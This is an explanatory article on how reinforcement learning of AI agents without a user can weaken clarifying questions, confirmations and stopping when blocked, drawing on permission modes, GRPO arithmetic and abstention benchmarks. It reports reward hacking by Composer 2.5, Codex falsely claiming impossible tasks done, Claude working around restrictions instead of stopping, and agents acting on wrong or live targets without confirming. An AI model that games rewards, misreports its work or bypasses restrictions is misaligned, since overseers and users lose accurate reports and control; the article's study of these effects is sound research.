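# Training AI agents without a user and deploying them with one: effects on asking and confirming

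## What differs between an agent's training and its use

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model tries tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the behaviour that earned higher scores. Much of this training uses simulated tasks with nobody to consult. When the finished agent is used in a product, the user who wrote the instruction is usually there to answer questions about it and to approve or forbid particular actions.

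This is a case of training-deployment mismatch, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained a model and those in which people use it. It raises two questions. The first is whether training without a user weakens an agent's habits of asking, seeking confirmation and stopping. There is no obvious reason for a habit to survive training that doesn't reward it, but only experiments can show whether it disappears. The second is whether developers should vary the permission setting across training tasks, so that the agent practises under close supervision as well as under none.

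### One bug fix, run twice

In an invented example, a company sells yearly subscriptions, and its program calculates the renewal date by adding one to the year. A customer who signs up on 29 February gets an error, because the following year has no such date. Somebody reports that sign-up crashes on leap days and asks for a fix. An agent receives the report and the code.

In training, the bug fix is a task in a training environment, which also includes the simulated computer, tools and grader that an agent practises with. *SWE-World* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, defines such a task by four things: a repository (the project's code and its history), the saved version to start from, the bug report, and the tests that a correct fix must pass. In *Agent-RLVR* (2025), the agent works inside a Docker container, a sealed-off software environment that a training system can easily create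 and discard. Some of the tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that the fix has broken nothing else. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that build some of these environments. They take past code changes, restore the repository to its state just before each change, and put the result in a container with a problem statement and hidden tests.

An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at a task, from instruction to score. In the bug-fix environments of *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on an openly released model, the agent can run commands and edit files for at most 200 turns. After the agent submits its work, the environment runs the project's tests to check whether the required ones have gone from failing to passing. The score is an outcome reward, meaning it depends only on the final result and not on how the agent reached it. In *SWE-World*, the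 outcome reward is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise.

The agent opens the subscription code and has to decide whether a leap-day subscription should renew on 28 February or 1 March. The bug report doesn't specify which, and there is nobody to ask. The agent picks 28 February and edits the function. It tries to run the tests, finds a package missing, and installs it. It also notices some customer records that the same bug damaged four years ago and rewrites them. This harms no one, because the customers are fictional and the container will soon be gone. The agent then submits its work and scores 1 if the hidden tests expect 28 February.

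Installing the missing package was the right move there. The instructions printed in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tell the agent that it may install missing packages or repair the environment when these keep it from running tests. (The same instructions forbid it, in capitals, to modify existing tests. An episode without a user can still have rules.)

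The product session starts with the same bug report and code, and the model again works inside a harness, the software that runs its tool calls, shows it the results and enforces permissions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program, the harness runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the turn is over. Training uses much the same loop, but in the product a person is present, which opens up choices at three points in the session.

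When the deployed agent reaches the renewal rule, it can ask which date the company wants. Before rewriting the damaged records, which now belong to real customers, it can describe the change and wait for approval. If the company's computer blocks the package installation, the agent can stop and report that it could not run the tests. In training, it had no one to ask for information or approval. It could have stopped, but only by submitting unfinished work for a grader to score.

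The size of the gap between training and use depends on the product. OpenAI (2025) reported in its system card addendum for the coding agent Codex that it trained the underlying model by RL on real coding tasks, so that the model runs tests repeatedly until they pass. At that time, Codex worked in a cloud container without internet access, and users inspected the result once the task was complete. This is much like a training episode, with a human reviewer instead of a grader. An agent running on a developer's own laptop, with live passwords and a connection to the customer database, is much further from its training conditions.

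The tasks may also differ. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in software work, notes that real requests often leave out necessary details. Builders of training tasks have good reason to avoid such gaps, because a score is meaningless if the test requires something the agent could not have known. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the agent preparing a task writes down which requirements follow from the prompt and the starting code before it looks at the hidden tests. This check makes the grading fairer, but it presumably also filters out some tasks in which asking a question would have been best.

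### Asking, confirming and stopping

An agent can have one of the three behaviours and lack the others, so they are worth distinguishing, though people often group them together as "checking in with the user".

A clarifying question asks for information that the agent needs but the instruction leaves out. The 28 February problem calls for one.

Confirmation is the agent's own request for approval before it takes a consequential action. The agent may already know what the user wants, but it asks because of the harm a mistake could do, and the user's approval authorizes it to proceed. An agent that asks clarifying questions may still fail to confirm. For example, it could ask five questions about date formats and then overwrite the customer table without asking for approval.

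Stopping when blocked means ending the work, or the blocked part of it, when a restriction or a missing permission prevents the agent from continuing. The agent doesn't need an answer, but somebody has to read its report. The alternative is to look for another route, which is sometimes the right choice. An agent should usually get past a missing package in a disposable container, whereas a refused permission on a company's computer is usually somebody's decision, but the agent sees an error message in both cases. According to a passage quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the behaviours in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were cases of the company's model Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping.

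An experiment by Ji and colleagues shows why it helps to keep asking and confirming separate. They built 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. The environment and correct action stayed fixed, while the wording varied in how clearly it stated the intended action, how precisely it identified the target, and how far a mistake would spread. They ran five combinations of agent and model with per-action approval switched off. The agent touched the wrong object or went further than the task required in between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which it acted.

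Most of the wrong-object errors came from vague targets, which a clarifying question would have resolved. The agents were almost as ready to act when there were signs that the action would affect a shared or live system, which looks more like a failure to confirm than a failure to ask. The experiment doesn't compare models before and after RL, so it can't show where the tendency comes from. The agents also ran in an autonomous mode, where it might be reasonable to assume that no one would reply. Still, given these results, it is hard to assume that current agents pause on their own when an instruction is vague or the stakes are high.

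### Confirmation and approval prompts

An approval prompt, such as a box that reads "Allow this command?", is a request for permission that the product's software raises regardless of what the model does. A user may take the prompt as a sign that the model is being cautious, but often it isn't one.

Claude Code Docs explain that the harness, not the model, enforces the permission rules in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Written instructions can shape what Claude attempts, but they don't change what the harness permits. For developers who build their own products on the same software, Claude Code Docs list two events that cause it to ask for the user's input. The permission rules trigger the first, when Claude requests a tool that no rule approves automatically. The second happens only if the model chooses to call AskUserQuestion, a tool whose only purpose is to ask the user a question.

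RL changes the model but not the harness's code, so training cannot remove an approval prompt. It can, for example, affect which commands the model proposes and whether the model gives up or tries another way when a command is refused.

The model's own habits still matter when the harness has approval prompts. The harness sorts actions by kind, such as editing a file or reaching the network, and cannot detect when the agent has guessed. The prompt for the edit to the renewal function looks the same whether the company or the agent chose 28 February. Users approve most of the prompts they see, and a user who approves this one may never notice that there was a decision to make.

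The harness can also remove the ability to ask. Claude Code Docs warn that a developer who gives Claude a restricted list of tools has to include AskUserQuestion, or Claude will be unable to ask clarifying questions. An agent that never asks may have lost the habit or may have no way to ask.

Approval is also distinct from containment. Lecture slides on agent permissions from UT Austin separate what an agent can touch, which the operating system enforces, from when it must ask. Codex has a setting for each. A container without internet access limits the damage from a bad command even if nobody reviews the command, but it does nothing about the wrong renewal date.

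### Permission modes

A permission mode is a product setting that determines which actions an agent can take without asking the user. Coding products offer modes ranging from requiring approval for every action to requiring no approval. Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode* lists six.

| Mode (name in the settings) | What runs without asking the user | What happens to the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
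| Manual (`default`) | File reads in the working folders and other actions that need no approval | Claude Code asks the user |
| Automatic edits (`acceptEdits`) | Also file edits and common file commands in the working folders | Claude Code asks the user |
| Planning (`plan`) | Reads, plus commands that a second model approves where that is available | Edits normally wait until the user approves a plan |
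| Review by a second model (`auto`) | Everything that passes the background checks | The second model blocks the action |
| Pre-approved actions only (`dontAsk`) | File reads and whatever the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses, without asking |
| No prompts (`bypassPermissions`) | Nearly everything | A short list of exceptions still prompts |

The leap-day fix would go differently in each mode. In manual mode, the user sees the edit before Claude makes it. With automatic edits, Claude adds the new renewal rule without asking, though a command that rewrites the customer database would still trigger a prompt. The choice of date is most likely to come up in time in planning mode, because Claude explores the code and tends to ask its questions before it proposes any change.

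In auto mode a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. According to Claude Code Docs, by default it blocks actions such as deployments to live systems and mass deletion of cloud storage. It also treats limits the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", as grounds for blocking, although a limit can get lost when the software condenses a long conversation. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. In an unattended run with no way to prompt, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues the task.

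Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt explicitly relies on them. How often a deployed agent asks therefore reflects the product's instructions as well as the agent's training. In recent versions, auto is the default mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, so many users no longer start a session by approving each command.

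The last two modes in the table treat questions in opposite ways. `dontAsk` is for automated jobs and never waits for input, so it blocks the AskUserQuestion tool even if the user has explicitly allowed it. `bypassPermissions` skips nearly every approval prompt, but the tool still works in an interactive session. Anthropic recommends `bypassPermissions` only for isolated containers and virtual machines, so it is the product setting most like a training environment, except that a user may be present.

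Good behaviour depends on the mode. Asking for confirmation before rewriting customer records is largely redundant in manual mode, because the harness will probably prompt the user anyway. It is useless in an overnight `dontAsk` job, when no user is there to answer. If prompts are off but the user is present, asking may be the only thing that prevents the agent from changing the database based on a wrong guess. An agent trained only in a container, with no prompts and no user, has had no chance to learn these differences.

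## Coding tasks graded by tests

Coding suits training without a user because a program can check the result. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, the vast majority of agent training relies on test suites to determine whether a task is complete. The leap-day fix is one such task. Whether asking a question can ever increase the agent's reward in it depends on how the builders designed the environment.

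### Building the environment

Many coding environments follow the design of SWE-bench, a set of tasks for testing models. *Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (2024) explains that each task starts from an issue (a bug report or change request) that the developers of an open-source project have already resolved. The hidden tests are those that failed before the human-written fix and passed after it.

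Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the task is solved, while pass-to-pass tests check that existing behaviour still works. *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generated coding tasks automatically and accepted a task only if its fail-to-pass tests failed on the original code and passed with a reference solution. This check removes broken tasks and guarantees that an agent that leaves the code unchanged scores 0.

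*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attempt ends and is graded in OpenHands, a harness used in the paper to test agents. The agent works until it calls a finish action or reaches a maximum number of steps. OpenHands then extracts a patch (a record of the lines the agent changed), applies it to a fresh copy of the environment, and runs the tests there. Training systems do much the same. Only the patch is graded, so any explanation, warning or question the agent wrote along the way has no effect on the score.

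### What happens to a question

Suppose the agent in the leap-day task asks which renewal date the company wants. Nobody receives the message. Some harnesses treat a message without a tool call as the end of the attempt, so the patch is empty, the fail-to-pass tests still fail, and the agent scores 0. Other harnesses send back an error or an automatic instruction to continue, so the agent has used a turn and still has to pick a date.

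If asking a question ends the attempt, the agent loses whatever chance a guess had of passing the tests. If the agent asks and then guesses, it scores about the same as if it had only guessed, so the reward barely distinguishes an agent that asks first from one that doesn't. In neither case can the question raise the score, because no answer comes back. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, make the related criticism that coding benchmarks give an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement the same score as one that would have asked to be certain.

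### What codex-1 and Composer 2.5 practised

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) covers codex-1, the model behind the early version of Codex. OpenAI trained codex-1 to run tests until they pass, follow instructions precisely, and write code in the style that human developers submit. The addendum doesn't give the reward formula, so it is unclear how much of the score came from tests.

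OpenAI reports that in early testing, Codex often claimed to have completed impossible tasks, such as modifying code that didn't exist. A human developer would have asked what the user meant, or at least reported the problem. To address this, OpenAI trained the model in some environments where key files were missing and others where the container held a different repository from the one the task assumed. It rewarded the model for correctly acknowledging missing resources, limits of the environment and uncertainty, and penalized it for results inconsistent with its actions. On synthetic tasks of this kind, the share in which the agent correctly said it couldn't complete the task rose from 0.15 to 0.85.

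So an agent can learn to stop and report even in episodes without a user, if the reward covers doing so. OpenAI gives no figure for the model before its coding RL, so the low starting point may have had causes other than that training. Clarifying questions are harder to train this way than honest reports, because they need a person or program that knows the answer, not just a grader.

The second example comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way of manufacturing tasks called feature deletion. An agent receives a working codebase with a large set of tests and deletes code so that particular features disappear while everything else still runs. The model in training then has to write the missing features again, and the tests provide the reward. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as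 for its predecessor, and selected or created harder ones as the model improved. (Cursor also trains Composer on signals from real users, but feature-deletion tasks have none.)

Rebuilding a feature you have never seen requires details such as the signature of a deleted function (its name and the inputs it accepts). At work, you might ask a colleague for them. In one episode, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache from a Python type-checking tool, worked out the file format, and recovered a deleted signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor treats both as reward hacking (scoring well in a way the builders didn't intend).

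The two episodes also show that an agent with nobody to ask may search whatever it can reach instead. This is often a good habit, since users don't want to be asked questions the agent could answer by reading the code. It is a worse habit when the missing detail is a decision only the user can make, or when the agent can reach files the user never meant to share.

### Eight attempts at one issue

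The training procedure still has to turn scores into changes in the model. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length introduction to the subject, traces to the DeepSeekMath paper. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (score of the attempt − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

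The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. A positive advantage makes the steps in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. *WEAVE* (2026), a paper on building tasks for coding agents, uses groups of eight attempts.

In a hypothetical set of eight attempts at the leap-day issue, 28 February and 1 March are equally likely to be the date that passes the hidden tests. The agent guesses in six attempts and passes in three of them. In the other two, it asks, gets no answer, and scores 0. The mean score is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.484.

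| What the agent did | Attempts | Score | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessed the expected date | 3 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Guessed the other date | 3 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Asked | 2 | 0 | −0.77 |

A question gets the same advantage as a wrong guess, but the six guesses average +0.26 because half of them passed, so the update favours guessing over asking. When GRPO works from a single final score, it assigns the same advantage to the whole attempt. If an agent read the right file, noticed the ambiguity and then asked, the update from this group alone would make all three steps less likely.

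The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let *q* be the proportion of attempts that ask and *p* the chance that a guess passes. The mean score is (1 − *q*)*p*. Before division by the standard deviation, guesses average *qp* above the mean and questions fall (1 − *q*)*p* below it, so the gap between them is always *p*. Asking therefore scores lower on average than guessing whenever a guess has any chance of passing, and the gap grows as that chance rises.

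The same reasoning suggests roughly how the habit of asking would fade. In a simplified model that can only ask or guess, an average update lowers the log-odds of asking in proportion to *p* × *q* × (1 − *q*). The product *q* × (1 − *q*) is about 0.19 at *q* = 0.25 and about 0.01 at *q* = 0.01. This makes the average update about nineteen times smaller when one attempt in a hundred contains a question than when one in four does, because there are fewer questions to penalize. Asking would probably decline quickly at first and then linger at a low rate.

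Some developers change the formula. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the division by the standard deviation. In the leap-day example, guesses would then average +0.125 and questions −0.375, so training would still favour guessing over asking. The report explains that the division can greatly magnify small differences in behaviour when every attempt is equally correct. Suppose all eight attempts pass, but a small length penalty lowers one score from 1 to 0.99 because the agent stopped to ask something. With the division, that attempt's advantage is −2.65, much worse than the −0.77 for getting the date wrong in the leap-day example.

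### Why the habit might survive

The arithmetic shows only the direction of one kind of update. Whether the trained agent asks fewer questions depends on how often such updates occur and on the rest of its training.

GRPO can only penalize questions that the model asks, so if the issues are complete and the model never asks, training puts no direct pressure against asking. Task builders try to supply complete issues. Human reviewers created SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks, by removing issues that left out too much or had faulty tests. The eight-attempt example applies only if an incomplete issue remains after such filtering.

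A common filter may help keep such issues in the training set, though. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training an open model with a filter that removed coding tasks the model solved reliably or never solved. If an issue left out something impossible to guess, such as the exact wording of an error message, the model would probably fail every attempt and the filter would remove the issue. The leap-day issue would stay, because the model solves it about half the time. If other developers filter in the same way, the incomplete issues that remain will mostly be ones where guessing sometimes works.

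RL that scores finished solutions can also change working habits that the score doesn't measure. *CodeMidas* (2026) compared early and late attempts during RL on coding tasks. The number of times the agent read or searched files before its first edit rose from 27.2 to 40.1, and the number of distinct checks it ran after its last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53. Neither count covers questions to a user, though more reading could well make some questions unnecessary.

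Agents can even stop gathering information during training. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), a system learned to answer questions using a search tool and was rewarded for its final answer. Between training steps 300 and 400, the share of runs without any search rose from 0.5% to 100%. Accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%, although the system now almost always produced an answer. The drop in accuracy suggests that abandoning search was a failure of the training run rather than a way to earn more reward, but the paper doesn't isolate which training choice was responsible. Searching isn't the same as asking a person, but the result is still a useful warning because the system stopped using a tool that worked.

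Other parts of training can counteract the loss of asking. Standard GRPO penalizes moving too far from a reference model, usually the model before RL, which should help preserve a habit of asking if the model had one. Later training can also restore the habit. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward for questions about information the task was missing, whereas other schemes penalize every question. The model's questions and pass rate both improved. Training only on database queries improved its questions in software tasks, and vice versa. There was no clear evidence that the starting model had lost the skill, so the experiment is better evidence that RL can teach asking than that RL can restore it.

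Finally, a model may learn that asking is useless in automated coding tasks without concluding the same about other settings, because the prompts for these tasks are recognizable. The instructions that Vijayvargiya and colleagues print begin with the location of an uploaded repository, then give a numbered procedure: explore the code, reproduce the error, edit, rerun the script, and consider edge cases. A model could stop asking after prompts like this and still ask when a user types two vague lines into a chat window. How far the habit of not asking spreads beyond such prompts is an empirical question, and probably the most important unknown in the argument.

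### Ambig-SWE

A researcher could test whether training without a user affects how often agents ask questions by training two copies of one model on the same tasks, answering questions from only one copy, and comparing how often each asks afterwards. The tests below instead compare finished models, whose developers trained them in different and largely undisclosed ways. These tests can show how often agents ask and how much worse they do when they don't, but a difference between two models could come from almost anything in their training.

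Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on agents in full repositories. They took the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-4o summarize each one, keeping the general problem but leaving out details needed to solve it. They ran six models in three settings. In the Full setting, the agent received the original issue. In the Hidden setting, it received the summary and could not interact with anyone. In the Interaction setting, it received the summary and could question a user simulated by GPT-4o, which was given the full issue and the files that needed changes. If the issue didn't contain an answer, the simulated user replied that it didn't have the information.

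When the instructions required models to interact, asking improved every model's performance, by up to 74% over the Hidden setting. No model fully matched its performance in the Full setting. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of that performance, and Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%.

A separate experiment tested whether the models could tell when they needed to ask. Each agent received either a full issue or a summary, and one of three instructions. The neutral instruction told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it that success depended on having all the relevant details. The table gives two kinds of error for these two instructions.

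| Model | Didn't ask when details were missing: neutral | Same, strongest | Asked when the issue was complete: neutral | Same, strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

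The models almost never asked questions without an instruction about interaction, and their responses to such instructions varied widely. Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from missing most of the gaps to catching nearly all of them, but it also asked more unnecessary questions. It was evidently able to ask but needed prompting. Llama 3.1 70B asked about almost everything when given the strongest instruction. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when told to ask more, for no obvious reason.

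Qwen 3 Coder looks most like a model that has lost the habit of asking questions. It asked none under any of the three instructions. It still tended to skip them when interaction was compulsory, so the researchers added a phase in which it could output only questions. It then asked an average of 6.02 questions per issue, compared with 4.03 for Claude Sonnet 4, and extracted slightly more information, so it was capable of asking. The researchers attribute its behaviour to rigid adherence to SWE-bench's non-interactive routine and suspect that its training caused this.

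The eight-attempt example is consistent with that, and so is one of the paper's published episodes. Given a summary of an issue about two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder recalled various technical standards, assumed that the existing cutoff of 70 was wrong, and wrote a correct fix. A test-based reward would have given this guess full credit. But Claude Sonnet 4 performs about as well on SWE-bench, and it asked in more than half of the cases with missing details, even under the neutral instruction. A model can evidently do well at test-graded coding and still ask questions.

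The set-up is artificial in some ways. The summaries omit more code and error messages than real users typically do, which should make the gaps easier to notice. The simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. The experiment on noticing gaps also counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code for longer before asking counted as not having asked.

### ClarEval and tests of newer models

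*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) leaves out the repository to measure question-asking by itself. It contains 2,250 test items, made by writing three vague versions of each of 750 short programming problems. One version omits the goal, one omits a necessary constraint, and one replaces a precise word with a loose one ("organize" for "sort"). A scripted user supplies a missing detail when the agent's question matches a list of trigger phrases.

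Among eleven agents, GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing constraints over a conversation and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93%, while CodeLlama-70B recovered 39%. GPT5-Coder needed an average of 1.5 turns to obtain a detail, and Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4, partly because it asked about one thing at a time. In a separate check, GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the problems in their vague form and 89.0% after clarification.

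Every agent in ClarEval had a system prompt telling it to ask about unclear instructions and not to guess. The scores therefore measure how well an agent asks when told to, not whether it asks by default. Differences between products are also hard to attribute to training. GPT-5 recovered 40% of the missing constraints inside the Aider harness and 75% inside Codex. Because the underlying models are closely related, much of that gap may come from the software around them.

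Newer models still benefit a great deal from asking. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on building software from 100 incomplete requests based on real jobs on Upwork, a freelancing site. The agents had to question a simulated client before working alone. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 67% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% without any contact with the client, 49% after asking its own questions, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. Its questions therefore closed a bit over 60% of the gap between having no contact and having the complete requirements. As in ClarEval, the instructions called for clarification, so the study did not test whether models ask without being told to.

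Trinh and colleagues let the agent decide whether to ask for missing information. Each of their software tasks has several gaps that become apparent only as the agent works, and the agent can question a simulated human at any time. With full information, four models passed between 67% and 85% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they passed between 1% and 9%. The drop is so large partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. Even with someone to ask, the agents resolved only 24% to 36% of the gaps.

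Models vary widely in how often they ask the user for missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models worked on office tasks with missing information and could ask a user at any point. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Deng and colleagues found a similar spread in long coding sessions with simulated users, some of whom couldn't read code. Claude Opus 5 asked for input on 55% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19%, but their overall scores were almost identical. Hy3, an open model, asked about as often as Claude Opus 5 and scored well below both. How often a model asks is therefore not a reliable guide to the quality of its work.

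In the same results, GLM-5.1 asked on 13% of its turns and its successor, GLM-5.2, on 37%. The increase could mean that test-graded training doesn't steadily reduce asking, or that the developer changed something else that offset the reduction. The comparison can't show which is true, but it suggests that a low rate of asking in one release needn't carry over to the next.

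## Mathematics problems with missing information

Testing the same model before and after RL training shows the effect of that training more clearly than comparing finished models. Researchers have done this with mathematics problems, which are easy to make unanswerable by deleting a fact. They measure abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer. If every training problem is complete, abstention earns no reward, just as asking a question earns none in a coding episode.

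### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, started with about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of them to be unanswerable. The model could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an unrealistic condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. For example, one original problem concerns subsets of the whole numbers from 1 to 2015, and the altered version says only "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged 86.93% of the alterations correct.

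They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using PPO (proximal policy optimization, an older RL method than GRPO). Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On a complete problem, a correct answer scored 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scored 0.

After training on complete problems only, all four models declined fewer unanswerable questions on all three test sets. On UMWP, a set of human-labelled word problems, the share that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined fell from 30% to 8%, a relative fall of 73%. The researchers report that the largest relative falls were above 80%. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined no more than 1% of the unanswerable questions in any set.

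All of the training problems were answerable, so the models never lost reward for correctly abstaining. Presumably they sometimes said "I don't know" to hard but answerable problems, scored 0, and learned to stop saying it on any problem, including those with missing information.

### Mixing in unanswerable problems

The researchers then trained fresh copies with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. Answering "I don't know" to these scored 1, and any other answer scored 0. The table compares the two kinds of training on UMWP and on AMC 2023, a set of 40 answerable competition problems.

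| Model | Declined on UMWP: complete problems only | Same, 10% unanswerable | Correct on AMC 2023: complete problems only | Same, 10% unanswerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

AMC 2023 shows the largest losses in accuracy. On the other four answerable sets, no model lost more than five percentage points.

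A 1% share had almost no effect on any of the models. A 10% share was enough for three of them, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely changed until the share reached 30%. Larger shares also reduced accuracy on answerable questions more. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B declined about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy on answerable ones fell from about 55% to 45%.

After training only on mathematics with the 10% mix, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. They may be right, but their tests included no answerable factual questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored just as well.

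### Later replications

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, ran a similar comparison using GRPO and a 3-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model declined 9.4% of unanswerable questions. A version trained without unanswerable questions declined 4.4%, and the full version, trained with them, declined 68.1%.

The models also sometimes wrongly said "I don't know" to questions that had answers. The original model did so 18.8% of the time, twice as often as it declined unanswerable questions, so its abstentions were nearly useless as a warning that a question had no answer. Training without unanswerable questions cut these false refusals to 0.5%, which fits the explanation that RL suppresses "I don't know" on all questions. The full version still wrongly declined 20.4% of answerable questions and answered 57.2% of them correctly, compared with 67.5% for the version trained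 without unanswerable questions.

In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same decline in newer models. They scored responses to 274 problems with missing facts, giving credit for asking, for a conditional answer (such as a formula containing the unknown quantity), and for declining. Training with PPO on complete problems lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 22.81 to 8.66 and Qwen3-14B's from 29.20 to 5.29. The same training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, from 37% to 65%, so it would look successful by the usual measures.

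They also trained models on a mix in which about 30% of the problems were missing a fact, with rewards that depended on the response: 1 for asking for the missing fact, 0.6 for a conditional answer, 0.3 for declining, −0.3 for a stated assumption and −1 for inventing the fact without saying so. Qwen3-8B's score rose to 51.73. The models learned to decline early in training, while questions and conditional answers increased more gradually. In shorter runs, a 10% share had a much weaker effect than 30%, which is another reason not to assume that 10% is enough in general.

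### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some questions leave out necessary facts, and others rest on false premises or have no known answer. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A second model judged the responses and counted a request for clarification as abstention, so the benchmark can't distinguish asking from declining to answer.

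Two reasoning models (trained to write out long reasoning before they answer) did much worse than the instruction-tuned models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B abstained on 46% of the questions where it should have, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The s1.1 32B model abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. The average drop is 24 percentage points, which the paper gives as "24%".

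This drop is weaker evidence about RL than it appears, because both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning that a stronger model had written. They may have picked up an effect of the stronger model's RL, but the comparison doesn't test RL directly. The evaluation also appended "Final Answer:" to s1.1's reasoning, which could discourage a model from saying that the problem has no answer.

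Tülu 3, a family of open models, allows a more direct comparison because its developers published versions from before and after the RL stage. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention fell from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter model and from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion one. The hallucination-tax study also found a drop, but a far larger one. The tests differ in several ways. AbstentionBench covers many subjects besides mathematics and accepts any expression of doubt, whereas Shi and colleagues counted only the exact phrase "I don't know". It isn't clear which difference matters most.

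Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models from six families with their instruction-tuned counterparts. Overall, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining. All the reasoning models abstained less accurately than the participants in a small online study.

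### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that answers an incomplete problem may have missed the gap, or may have noticed it and answered anyway. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, s1.1 is asked how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall, but the question omits the ladder's length and the speed of its base. Its reasoning mentions early on that the length is missing. The model then tries 5 metres because textbooks often use that length, tries 6 metres, works backwards from the multiple-choice options, and finally picks one with no sign of doubt.

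Reasoning models commonly seem to notice that information is missing without acting on it. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

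If models still notice when information is missing, it should be easier to get them to say so again. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention just by adding a system prompt that told models to ask for clarification or say "I don't know". Tsvilodub and colleagues used GRPO with a reward that penalized reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether anything was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

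### GRIL

In most of these experiments, the conversation ends when the model abstains. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the environment reply instead. In their method, GRIL (Grounded Reasoning via Interactive Reinforcement Learning), half the training problems lack a necessary fact. If the model writes "insufficient information", the environment supplies the missing sentence and the model can solve the problem. If the model answers without the fact, the environment replies that the answer is incorrect and lets it try again, for up to four turns in all.

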